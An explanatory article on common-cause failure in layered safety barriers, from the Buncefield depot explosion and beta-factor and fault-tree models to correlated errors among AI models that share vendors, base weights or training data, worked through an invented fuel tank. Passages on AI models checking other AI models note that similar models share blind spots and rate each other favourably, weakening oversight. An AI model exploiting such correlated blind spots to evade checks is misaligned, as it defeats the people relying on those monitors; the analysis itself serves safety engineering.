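# Common-cause failure in safety barriers that share AI models, data feeds or cloud services

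## Safety barriers, independence and common-cause failure

A safety barrier is a technical or human measure meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Examples include a relief valve on a boiler and an operator who watches a screen and can stop a pump. Most barriers are idle nearly all the time. A demand is an occasion when a barrier needs to act, and the barrier's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work on such an occasion.

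No barrier works every time, so engineers give hazardous plants several barriers against the same accident, expecting that they will not all fail at once. This approach is called defence in depth. The safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out five levels for a nuclear plant, of which the first prevents abnormal operation and the last limits the effects of a radioactive release. According to the glossary, defence in depth requires each level to be effective independently of the others.

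Safety barriers can easily lose their independence. Two barriers may use the same trained AI model, read the same measurements or run on the same cloud service, and one fault can then disable both. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more barriers from a shared cause. A shared dependency is a model, data source, service, design or organisation that the barriers have in common.

Two barriers are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails on the same demand. *ICT Security and Independence* (Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues, 2021), a study for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, gives the standard formula, P(B|A) = P(B), where A is the failure of the first barrier and B the failure of the second. The chance that both fail is then P(A) × P(B). If the barriers are dependent, the second is usually more likely to fail when the first has failed,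 and the product then understates the chance of losing both. Two devices with no physical connection can still be dependent, for instance because the same technician calibrates both with the same faulty instrument.

Barriers can also fail together by chance, without a common cause. A coincident failure is the failure of two or more barriers on the same demand, whatever the reason, so the term covers both these chance failures and any common-cause failure that occurs during a demand.

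An accident at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005 shows how hard it can be to tell common-cause failures from independent ones. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British major-hazard regulators' account of the causes, describes a tank that was filling with petrol overnight. An automatic gauge displayed the level in the control room and fed three alarms. At 03:05 the displayed level stopped rising, but the tank kept filling. All three alarms depended on that reading, so none sounded, and the supervisor, who relied on them, had no prompt to intervene. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the inlet valves, but it was inoperable for a different reason. Its check lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the contractor's staff had not fitted one, apparently because they thought the padlock was an anti-tamper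 device. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days.

The silence of the three alarms was clearly a common-cause failure. The gauge and the switch are harder to classify, because the answer depends partly on how far back the analyst traces the causes. The sticking gauge did not loosen the switch's lever, and at the level of equipment the two failed by coincidence. But the COMAH Competent Authority traced both failures to weak management. The gauge had stuck intermittently since a service in August, and neither the site's managers nor its contractors had responded effectively. The people who installed and operated the switch did not fully understand how it worked.

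### Redundancy, separation and diversity

Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same job. Two identical pumps on one cooling line are redundant. Redundancy protects well against faults that affect one item at a time, such as a worn bearing, but much less against a fault that both copies contain or a condition that affects both. Two power supplies plugged into one socket both stop when the socket loses power. Two copies of a program contain the same programming errors, and the same input will normally produce the same mistake in each. If the Buncefield tank had been fitted with two high-level switches of the same type, the contractor's misunderstanding would probably have led it to leave the padlock off both.

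Engineers use two main methods, separation and diversity, to make redundant barriers more independent. Separation gives barriers separate equipment, data, networks, locations or administration. Diversity means building them in different ways, so that one fault is less likely to affect them all. One method can't replace the other, because identical switches at opposite ends of a site may survive a local fire but still share a design error, and switches from two manufacturers may avoid that shared error but burn together if they are in the same cabinet.

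The IAEA glossary lists several forms of diversity, including different working principles, operating conditions, design teams, manufacturers and physical methods. One example is a protection system that acts on both a pressure limit and a temperature limit, so it can still work if the pressure is misjudged. According to the glossary, such differences reduce the possibility of common-cause failure. They do not eliminate it, because two teams may still work from the same mistaken specification.

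### Root causes, coupling factors and cascades

A common-cause failure requires both a root cause, which is the fault itself, and a coupling factor, which is the reason the fault affects several barriers. For the three Buncefield alarms, the root cause was a sticking gauge, and the coupling factor was that every alarm depended on that gauge's reading. Accident investigators often use "root cause" more broadly, for the management failings behind a fault, but reliability analysts need the narrower sense to distinguish the fault from the coupling factor.

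The distinction matters because an engineer can address either the root cause or the coupling factor. A better gauge sticks less often. Connecting one of the alarms to a second gauge prevents a single stuck gauge from silencing every alarm, although each gauge still sticks as often as before. It also helps against gauge faults that nobody has anticipated. Coupling factors include a common design, common software, the same installation crew, the same maintenance procedure and a common location. Engineers can find many of them in drawings, contracts and work schedules before any failure occurs.

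Onshus and colleagues point out that shared networks and software are harder to spot as dependencies than a pump's need for cooling. They list firewalls, operator stations, clock systems and domain controllers (the servers that check who may log in) among the components that safety and control systems on Norwegian petroleum installations now often share. A diagram of the safety functions could easily omit a clock or a login server, since neither detects a leak or closes a valve.

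In a cascade, one barrier's failure causes the next to fail. For example, a faulty controller might flood a network with messages and stop a second controller on the same network from responding. In a common-cause failure, the fault reaches each barrier without having to pass through the other. One can usually tell the two apart by imagining the first barrier replaced with one that works and everything else unchanged. If the second barrier would still fail, the cause was common to both; otherwise, the failure was a cascade.

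The two problems therefore need different remedies. Isolating the two controllers from each other stops the flood of messages, but two alarms that read the same gauge still depend on it even when they are isolated from each other.

Real systems can contain both patterns and others. Onshus and colleagues sort dependencies into four overlapping kinds: one system needs another to function, a failure in one system causes a failure in another, two systems contain the same component, or two systems are in the same place and so are exposed to the same conditions and people. The journal article from the same project, *Security and Independence of Process Safety and Control Systems* (2022), widens the fourth kind to cover any similarity in exposure, design, installation, use or maintenance. The wider version suits software better, because two programs can run on different continents and still be based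 on the same design.

### The test for an independent protection layer

The process industries, which include oil, gas and chemicals, have a formal test for which barriers an analyst may count. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an entry in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) glossary, defines a qualifying barrier as a device, system or action that can stop the accident sequence and is not impaired by the initiating event or by the action of any other protection layer. The initiating event is the fault or mistake that sets the accident in motion.

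The definition requires seven attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, access security, management of change, and a combined requirement for validation, maintenance and auditing. The Buncefield switch shows why independence alone is not enough. It was officially called the "independent high-level switch" and did not rely on the gauge, but it could not count as a protection layer because its owners did not understand it and left it inoperable after testing.

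Analysts apply the test in layer of protection analysis, a method for judging whether a plant has enough protection. As AIChE's *LOPA* explains, they consider one pair of cause and consequence at a time and credit only safeguards that are effective, auditable, and independent of both the initiating event and the components of other layers. Because this rule covers components, two alarms that read the same gauge do not count as independent, whereas the glossary's phrase about the action of other layers could be read as covering only cascades.

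Whether an alarm counts as an independent protection layer can depend on the initiating event. If the accident begins with a stuck gauge, none of the three Buncefield alarms qualifies, because the stuck gauge also keeps them from sounding. If it begins with a delivery sent to the wrong tank, the gauge may be working and the alarms may well sound, but an analyst could count them as one layer at most because they all depend on that gauge.

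In practice, analysts often assume that the layers are independent without verifying it. They normally take failure probabilities from standard tables and multiply them. Onshus and colleagues list this lack of verification among the method's weaknesses.

Full independence also has drawbacks. *Security and Independence of Process Safety and Control Systems* notes that it requires duplicate equipment, which adds complexity and can add hazards, such as extra flanges that may leak. The paper therefore accepts "sufficient independence", the point beyond which removing another dependency would make the plant less safe. This is a reasonable compromise, but an operator can only find that point after listing the dependencies, and the earlier study found that systematic analyses of them were lacking.

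### An invented tank with three barriers

The following plant is invented, and it serves as the worked example from here on. A tank of flammable liquid stands at a site with no permanent staff. Liquid arrives by pipeline, and the danger is an overflow. The tank has three barriers:

- **The warning model** is software built on an outside vendor's AI model. It follows the level in the tank and raises an alarm when the level looks abnormal.
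- **The shutdown controller** is a conventional program hosted in the cloud. It orders the inlet valve to close when the level passes a fixed limit. Without an order, the valve stays where it is.
- **The alarm assistant** is an AI assistant that sorts incoming alarms for a remote operator, who can stop the delivery. The assistant and the operator count as one barrier, because the operator relies on the assistant to bring the urgent alarm to the top of the list.

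The three barriers between the rising liquid and the overflow share dependencies that a drawing of the safety functions would not show. All three use the same data feed, a stream of measurements from one level sensor on the tank. All three also depend on a cloud identity service, which checks each program's credentials before letting it connect. The warning model and the alarm assistant both depend on the vendor's model. The assistant also sorts the warning model's alarms, so a failure could cascade from one barrier to the other if a burst of false warnings buried the one alarm that the operator needs to see.

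In the drawing, the warning model and the assistant share a model, and all three barriers share data and a service. Under the process-industry test, the plant has at most one independent protection layer, and it has none if the accident begins with a fault in the level feed. In that respect the plant is less protected than Buncefield, where the tank at least had a switch that did not depend on the gauge.

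### No answer and wrong answers

A barrier can fail by producing no output or the wrong output. If the shutdown controller cannot sign in, it sends no command to the valve. If the level feed freezes at half full, the controller runs normally but keeps the valve open. Each of the hypothetical tank's three shared dependencies can cause both kinds of failure.

| Shared dependency | If it gives no answer | If it gives a wrong answer |
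|---|---|---|
| Level feed | All three barriers lose sight of the level | All three act on a false level |
| Identity service | Any barrier that has to sign in again cannot connect | An intruder may gain access to all three |
| Vendor model | The warning model and the assistant stop; the controller still works | The warning model and the assistant may misjudge the same event; the controller still works |

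Silence is usually easier to design for than a wrong answer. A simple timer can detect that messages have stopped and move the plant to its safe state, the condition a system should enter when nothing can control it reliably. For the tank, that means a closed inlet valve. A wrong answer does not trigger the timer, so detecting it requires a comparison with something that does not share the fault, such as a second sensor or a person who looks into the tank.

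The advantage disappears when a working device also sends no signal. The Buncefield switch was supposed to do nothing until the petrol reached it, so a failed switch and a working one looked the same from the control room. Software can also make a missing measurement look normal. If the tank's sensor stops transmitting and the program that distributes the feed keeps repeating the last value it received, all three barriers receive the old value as if it were current.

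## How a shared cause changes the chance that every barrier fails

Suppose each of the three barriers on the invented tank fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. At a site with ten demands a year, the tank would overflow about once every 100,000 years on average.

Multiplying failure probabilities as if barriers were independent makes a stack of mediocre barriers look extremely safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do a similar calculation for methods of keeping AI systems from causing harm. If ten methods each failed with probability 0.1 and were independent, the probability that all ten failed together would be 1 in 10 billion. If each failed exactly when the others did, the probability would be 0.1, and nine of the ten would add nothing.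 Most real sets of barriers probably lie between these extremes, which are so far apart that an analyst needs some way to estimate the dependence.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest approach is to assume that a fixed fraction of each barrier's failures, called the beta factor (β), comes from a cause shared with the other barriers. K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, calls it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. If a barrier has a failure rate λ, the model assigns (1 − β)λ to the barrier's own faults and βλ to faults that disable every barrier at once. The same split works for the probability of failure on demand.

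With a beta factor of 5% for the tank, the shared part of each barrier's failure probability is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Each barrier's own faults account for the remaining 0.0095, and the chance that three separate faults coincide is 0.0095³, a little under 1 in a million. The chance that all three barriers fail is therefore about 5 in 10,000, roughly 500 times higher than if they were independent. With ten demands a year, the site should expect an overflow about once in 200 years.

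Almost all of that total comes from the shared part. Halving the beta factor would therefore halve the chance of an overflow, while adding a fourth barrier with the same beta factor would barely change it.

The calculation is slightly different for barriers that can fail unnoticed between tests. For two identical devices, either of which is enough to prevent the accident, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure on demand as approximately

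[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ is the time between tests. A single device has an average of about λτ/2, so one that fails on 1 demand in 100 has λτ = 0.02. If β is zero, the formula gives 1.33 in 10,000 for the pair, a third more than the 1 in 10,000 that simple multiplication gives. The reason is that hidden faults accumulate until the next test, so both devices are most likely to be faulty late in the same interval. With a beta factor of 5%, the shared term adds 5 in 10,000 and is about four times as large as the other term.

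### Usual values and the evidence for them

Analysts often take the beta factor from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions on matters such as separation, diversity, training and environmental control. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the answers lead to a value between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, the devices that process readings and determine the response, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements, such as valves. For the tank, values from 0.5% to 10% would put the chance of losing all three barriers between about 0.5 and 10 in 10,000.

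In an older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, an assessor uses expert judgement to grade eight aspects of the design, operation and environment from "a" (worst) to "e" (best). The assessor then adds up the weights attached to the grades and divides the total by 50,000 to get the beta factor. The result is 0.30 if every grade is the worst and about 0.001 if every grade is the best.

Rausand and Lundteigen list several criticisms of the IEC checklist. Even designers find many of the questions ambiguous, and the standard does not explain the scores, which seem somewhat arbitrary. Making one or two improvements may not change the result, so operators have little encouragement to make them.

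Field data are scarce, and some suggest higher values. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a 1981 study of hardware by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who claimed to have some data for beta factors between 7% and 40%. He calls the data scanty but uses the study's example to show the effect of common causes. Three components protect a plant, at least two must work, and the system may fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, each component could fail on up to 18 demands in 1,000, but a realistic allowance for common causes lowers that limit to about 5 in 1,000.

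More recent evidence comes from the Norwegian petroleum industry. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives beta factors and checklists for particular types of equipment, based on operating experience. A review of about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities found beta factors higher than those in many data sources. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), a collection of reliability data for safety equipment, also has updated values, based on more field experience than those in the 2013 edition.

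These figures describe physical devices and conventional control equipment. They are little help in choosing a beta factor for two products built on the same AI model, so the 5% for the tank is only an illustration.

### Where a fixed fraction misleads

The beta factor may change as the barriers improve. Suppose the tank's owner halves each barrier's failure probability, from 1% to 0.5%, by fixing only faults that affect that barrier alone. The shared part of that probability is still 0.0005, so the true beta factor has doubled to 10% and the chance of an overflow is still about 5 in 10,000. An analyst who kept the old 5% would estimate about half that chance. Littlewood raises the possibility that work on individual channels might leave the common faults largely untouched, but he found little hard evidence either way.

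The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause disables every barrier. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that its shared term is therefore the same whether a system needs one working device out of two or two out of three. On the tank, a fault in the vendor's model leaves the shutdown controller working, so a single beta factor for all three barriers would either count the controller as failed or ignore the fault. More detailed models exist, such as the multiple beta-factor model, but they need more data.

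The most serious difficulty for the tank is that its barriers differ. Fleming's original model was for identical channels with the same failure rate. To apply it to different devices, analysts sometimes use the geometric mean of their failure rates, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider adequate when the rates are of the same order of magnitude. When the rates are further apart, the method can give impossible answers. If one barrier fails on 1 demand in 10 and the other on 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean is about 0.0032. With a beta factor of 5%, the shared part is then 1.6 in 10,000, so the two barriers would fail together more often than the better one fails at all.

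### Writing the shared event into a fault tree

When barriers differ but the analyst knows what they share, it is better to include the shared event by name. The analyst can do this in a fault tree, which works back from an unwanted event to the faults that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur to produce the event above, and an OR gate means that one is enough.

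For now, the tree below covers only the tank's dependence on the cloud identity service. It assumes that every barrier has to sign in at the time of the demand.

```
All three barriers fail (AND)
├── Warning model fails (OR)
│   ├── W: its own fault
│   └── S: identity service unavailable
├── Shutdown controller fails (OR)
│   ├── C: its own fault
│   └── S: identity service unavailable
└── Alarm assistant fails (OR)
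    ├── A: its own fault
    └── S: identity service unavailable
```

S appears three times, but it is one event. The analyst has to simplify the tree's logic before putting in any numbers:

(W or S) and (C or S) and (A or S) = S or (W and C and A)

The result gives the tree's two minimal cut sets, {S} and {W, C, A}. Each is a set of events that is just enough to cause the unwanted event. {S} contains only the identity-service outage, so that outage alone defeats all three barriers.

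If the service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, the joint failure probability cannot be lower than 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the figure for independent barriers. Adding more barriers that need the same service cannot lower this minimum. An analyst who skipped the simplification and multiplied a 1% chance of failure for each barrier at the AND gate would get 1 in a million again, because the calculation would treat one outage as three separate events.

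The floor could be higher still if the outage also helped cause the demand. Suppose the program that stops pipeline deliveries signs in through the same service. An outage could then prevent it from stopping the flow of liquid while also disabling the barriers, so the demand would tend to occur during the 0.1% of the time when none of them worked.

The tree also needs the other two shared dependencies, a false reading on the level feed (F) and a fault in the vendor's model (M). F belongs under all three barriers and M under the warning model and the assistant, so the minimal cut sets become {F}, {S}, {M, C} and {W, C, A}. Suppose M occurs on 0.5% of demands and the controller's own faults on 0.9%. The pair {M, C} then contributes 45 failures per million demands. The warning model and the assistant would each have 0.4% left for their own faults, so {W, C, A} contributes about 0.14 per million.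 Diversity between the controller and the vendor's model is valuable, but the plant still has only two effective barriers against misjudgement, although the drawing shows three.

Rausand and Lundteigen call this method explicit modelling and recommend it where data are available on the specific cause. In their example, two pressure sensors can both miss a high pressure because solids have plugged their common connection to the process or someone has miscalibrated them. For the remaining causes, which nobody has identified or measured, they add a single common-cause event and estimate its probability with a model such as the beta factor. An analyst who does both should exclude the named causes from the beta factor to avoid counting them twice.

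### Failures that depend on the difficulty of the case

Barriers can also fail together when nothing they use has broken down. Some situations are harder to judge than others, so if one program misjudges a case, another is more likely to misjudge it too. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), works out the consequences for separately developed programs.

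They imagine the whole population of programs that different programmers might write for one task. For each possible case, θ is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, which is also the chance that a program picked at random would fail. Two programs picked separately both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaging over all the cases that occur in use gives

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

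where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs from case to case. The term E[θ]² is what an analyst would get by multiplying the two programs' average failure probabilities. The variance is the error in that calculation. Since a variance cannot be negative, separately developed programs can never do better than independence on average, and they match it only if every case is equally difficult.

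Suppose that foam in the tank disturbs the level readings on 1% of demands. On those demands each barrier has a 50% chance of failing (θ = 0.5), and on all others the chance is 0.5% (θ = 0.005). For simplicity, assume too that the barriers fail independently once the case is fixed. Each barrier then fails on just under 1% of demands overall:

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995

The chance that a given pair fails together is

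0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² = 0.00252

or about 26 times what independence predicts. For all three, the same calculation with cubes gives 0.00125, about 1,270 times the independent figure.

This is because each failure makes it more likely that foam is present. Foam is present on only 1% of demands, but it accounts for half of any one barrier's failures. Once one barrier has failed, the chance that foam is present is therefore 50%, and the chance that the next barrier fails rises from 1% to about 25%. Once two have failed, foam is almost certainly present, and the third barrier's chance of failing is about 50%.

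The next table compares the four calculations for two, three and four barriers. It shows how many demands per million every barrier fails on, if each barrier fails on about 10,000.

| Assumption | Two barriers | Three barriers | Four barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Beta factor of 5% | 590 | 501 | 500 |
| Shared service unavailable 0.1% of the time | 1,081 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
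| 1% of cases difficult for every barrier | 2,525 | 1,250 | 625 |

An extra barrier still helps with difficult cases, but it only halves the joint failures, whereas an independent one would cut them by a factor of 100. If θ were 1 on the difficult cases, an extra barrier would not help at all. A level feed frozen at half full produces such cases, since any barrier that trusts it will fail.

The result also depends on how often the difficult cases occur. If the site began to store a liquid that foamed on 5% of demands, each barrier's failure probability would rise from about 1% to 3%, but the chance of all three failing would rise fivefold, to 6,250 per million.

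Low failure rates do not show that failures are independent. In an invented example, Eckhardt and Lee consider a system that takes the majority vote of programs drawn from a population that fails on average on 2 cases in 10,000. Keeping the system's failure probability below 1 in a billion would require five programs if failures were independent, but requires 17 under their model. On a case where 60% of the population fails, most of the votes will tend to be wrong, and adding more programs makes a wrong result more likely.

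Physical equipment shows the same pattern. Littlewood describes a model that Hughes published in 1987, in which a harsh operating environment corresponds to the difficult case. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Hughes's idea of an environment can include the maintenance policy.

These models explain joint failure better than they predict it for a particular plant. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that measuring θ for even one case would require many separately developed programs. The results are also averages, so a particular pair of programs may fail on entirely different cases. Experiments, including Knight and Leveson's test of 27 separately written programs, still support the central point.

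The tank's two AI barriers do not meet even Eckhardt and Lee's starting assumption of separate development, because they share the vendor's model. In the extreme case, where both make exactly the same mistakes, the second barrier would add no protection, and both would fail on 9,950 demands per million, compared with 2,525 for separately developed programs with the same θ.

### Barriers built by different methods

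Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so a case may be hard for programs built by method A and easy for those built by method B. The chance that one of each fails on the same case is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

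The last term is the covariance. It is positive if cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, negative if they tend to be easier than average for B, and zero if there is neither tendency. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, differently built barriers could in theory fail together less often than if they were independent.

Suppose that A and B each have a 50% chance of failing on their own hardest 1% of cases and a 0.5% chance on the rest. If the same cases are hard for both, A and B fail together about 26 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If only half of A's hard cases are also hard for B, they fail together about 13 times as often, and if one in ten are, about three times as often. The covariance between their failures is zero only when 1 in 100 of A's hard cases is also hard for B, because a case that is hard for A is then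 no more likely than any other to be hard for B. If no cases are hard for both, the covariance is negative and joint failures are about a quarter less frequent than under independence.

Separate teams and different programming languages do not guarantee so little overlap. An odd filling pattern might confuse the tank's warning model without affecting the controller, but a false level reading on their shared feed could defeat both. If it defeats both on 1 in 1,000 demands, their joint failure rate is at least ten times that of an independent pair. The shared feed keeps the covariance positive however different the programs are, unless there is enough negative covariance elsewhere to offset it, which is hardly plausible here.

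Littlewood and colleagues think that different methods will nearly always produce somewhat different patterns of difficulty, and that the covariance between those patterns will probably still be positive. Two programs built by different methods would then fail together less often than two built by one method of equal quality, but more often than if their failures were independent. Data from Knight and Leveson's programs gave a positive correlation. Another experiment, with deliberately planted errors, gave a negative one, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

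*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. Ghanem argues that shared training data and a common base model increase the covariance, because a model tends to overlook the same flaws it tends to produce. He presents this as a hypothesis for the building, defending and testing roles together, because nobody has yet measured it across all three.

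A barrier can be a poor choice even when the covariance is zero. Suppose method B produces programs that fail on 30% of cases, with every case equally difficult. Its failures are independent of A's, but an A program and a B program would fail together on about 0.3% of cases. Two separately developed A programs, with the 1% of hard cases described above, would fail together on about 0.25%. Littlewood and colleagues note more generally that a very different method may still be the wrong partner if its programs are much less reliable. They can also construct examples in which three programs built by three methods do worse under a majority vote than three built by one method.

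## One model or model family behind several barriers

The invented tank's warning model and alarm assistant both use the same AI model from one vendor, so they can fail together if the model misjudges a situation or if the vendor changes or withdraws it. The owner could use a different model in one of the two products, but the benefit depends on how closely the replacement is related to the original.

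### From one hosted model to rival vendors

The two products currently share a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers and answers requests over the internet. The products differ only in that one sends the model level readings and the other sends it a list of alarms. The difference in tasks gives some protection, since a mistake about readings need not come with a mistake about alarms. But both replies come from the same weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's answers.

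The owner could instead fine-tune two copies of one base model, which means continuing each copy's training on a smaller set of examples, such as tank readings for one and alarm logs for the other. Each copy should get better at its own job, but both will probably keep the base model's mistakes on anything the new examples don't cover. If the owner can run both copies on its own computers, the vendor can no longer change them or switch them off remotely.

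Two models from one vendor may have separate weights but still share much of their training data, and the same company tests them and decides when to update or retire them. Some vendors also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which can pass on the larger model's mistakes.

Models from rival vendors are more independent, because neither company can update or withdraw the other's product. But both companies may have trained on much the same public text, and a buyer can't always tell how independent two products are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports an unexpected similarity between Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one test, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement of a direct link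 between the two models.

### What a change of vendor leaves in place

Ghanem divides this kind of relationship into six dimensions. He calls everything that shapes a model's errors its "generative substrate", and he treats sharing as a matter of degree. He devised the dimensions for software work, but they apply to other barriers with little change.

| Dimension | What two barriers may have in common | What this can cause |
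|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Overlapping training data | The same idea of what is normal, and the same exposure to false examples planted by an attacker |
| Model lineage | The same base weights, "teacher" model or family of architectures | Nearly identical errors; an input designed to fool one model may also fool the other |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same feedback, safety training and tests | Similar habits of refusal, and a preference for their own answers when judging |
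| Toolchain and context | The same instructions, software tools or reference documents | One configuration error or malicious instruction affects both |
| Verification method | Both rely on learned patterns | Both overlook the same cases, where a fixed rule or a proof might not |
| Basis of the check | The same expectation or written specification | A mistake in the specification passes every check |

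According to Ghanem, choosing a different vendor addresses the shared training procedure but only part of the shared lineage, because rival vendors may still use the same type of architecture or start from a common base. Their training data usually still overlap. He cites a study in which programs written by nine models from several vendors contained broadly the same coding errors.

The tank's owner has more control over the other dimensions. If an engineer moves the alarm assistant to a new vendor but copies the old instructions word for word, any error in those instructions carries over. The shutdown controller already uses a different verification method, since it compares the level with a fixed limit. But if an engineer took that limit from an outdated drawing of the tank and gave the warning model the same drawing, both barriers would rely on the same mistaken specification.

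The six dimensions show where to look for dependence but not how strong it is. Researchers have mostly measured its strength by comparing the mistakes of models whose answers are public.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Models trained on overlapping data can all fail on the same cases, even when each model is accurate overall. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses a rare group of cases that happens to be missing from a shared training set. On the tank, this might be an unusual filling pattern that appears in 1 record in 1,000. If a vendor trains on 1,000 records picked at random, the chance that none shows the pattern is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Every model trained on those records may then fail on the pattern, and retraining on the same records won't help because they contain no examples of it. With two separate sets of 1,000 records, the chance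 that both lack the pattern is about 14%.

Kim and colleagues looked for shared mistakes in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The first, from the AI platform Hugging Face, contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. The second, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The average there was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair of models in the Hugging Face data and 97.5% of pairs in HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

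These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake on questions that both got wrong, not the probability that both fail together. The match rate matters most for a plant that compares two models' answers, because a mismatch can alert the operator to an error, while the same wrong answer from both looks normal. For barriers that act separately, two different mistakes can be just as bad as two identical ones.

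Models with a common origin were more likely to make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points in the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points in HELM, with the other recorded characteristics held equal. A common base architecture added 7.6 points in the Hugging Face data. Kim and colleagues could not test this in HELM because many of its models are proprietary. Models with the same architecture can have different base weights, so this is only indirect evidence about fine-tunes. The effect can be much larger for more closely related models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and a Llama 3.2 model that also handles images gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which fits the researchers' understanding that Meta based the image model on the related text model.

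More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. When two models were both wrong in HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often if each model's accuracy was one standard deviation above average than if both were average, even if they came from different companies. The increase in the Hugging Face data was 5 points. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the errors of accurate models were again more closely correlated. The effect of coming from the same company was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in that test.

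Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a measure that allows for accuracy. Raw agreement is misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

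Here c_obs is the observed agreement. A language model gives each option a probability, so the researchers calculate the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities, and then average over all the questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement to expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

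where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option and n is the number of options. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent ones would, 1 if they always agree, and negative if they agree less often than independent models.

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28, which is a little over a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

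Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They also found that models tend to score other models higher when they make similar mistakes, which matters when one AI system checks another.

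A buyer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes. That pair may still be the safer choice, because accurate models make fewer mistakes overall, but the second model will probably add less protection than the buyer would expect from its accuracy.

### Correlations measured in 2026

Most models in these collections are now old. Two studies from 2026 add a different kind of evidence, but they also tested older models.

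In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He defined the error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so he repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions where this seemed likely. The average correlation hardly changed.

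The correlations don't quite establish Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to a single noisy source. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and any two models share the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. For example, two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a more convincing sign of a common bias.

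*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gave small open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM) questions with one true and one false answer, and marked each response right or wrong. Copies of one model can answer differently because the software picks words partly at random, but their errors still had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 between different models. The questions came from a test about popular misconceptions, which may have raised both figures.

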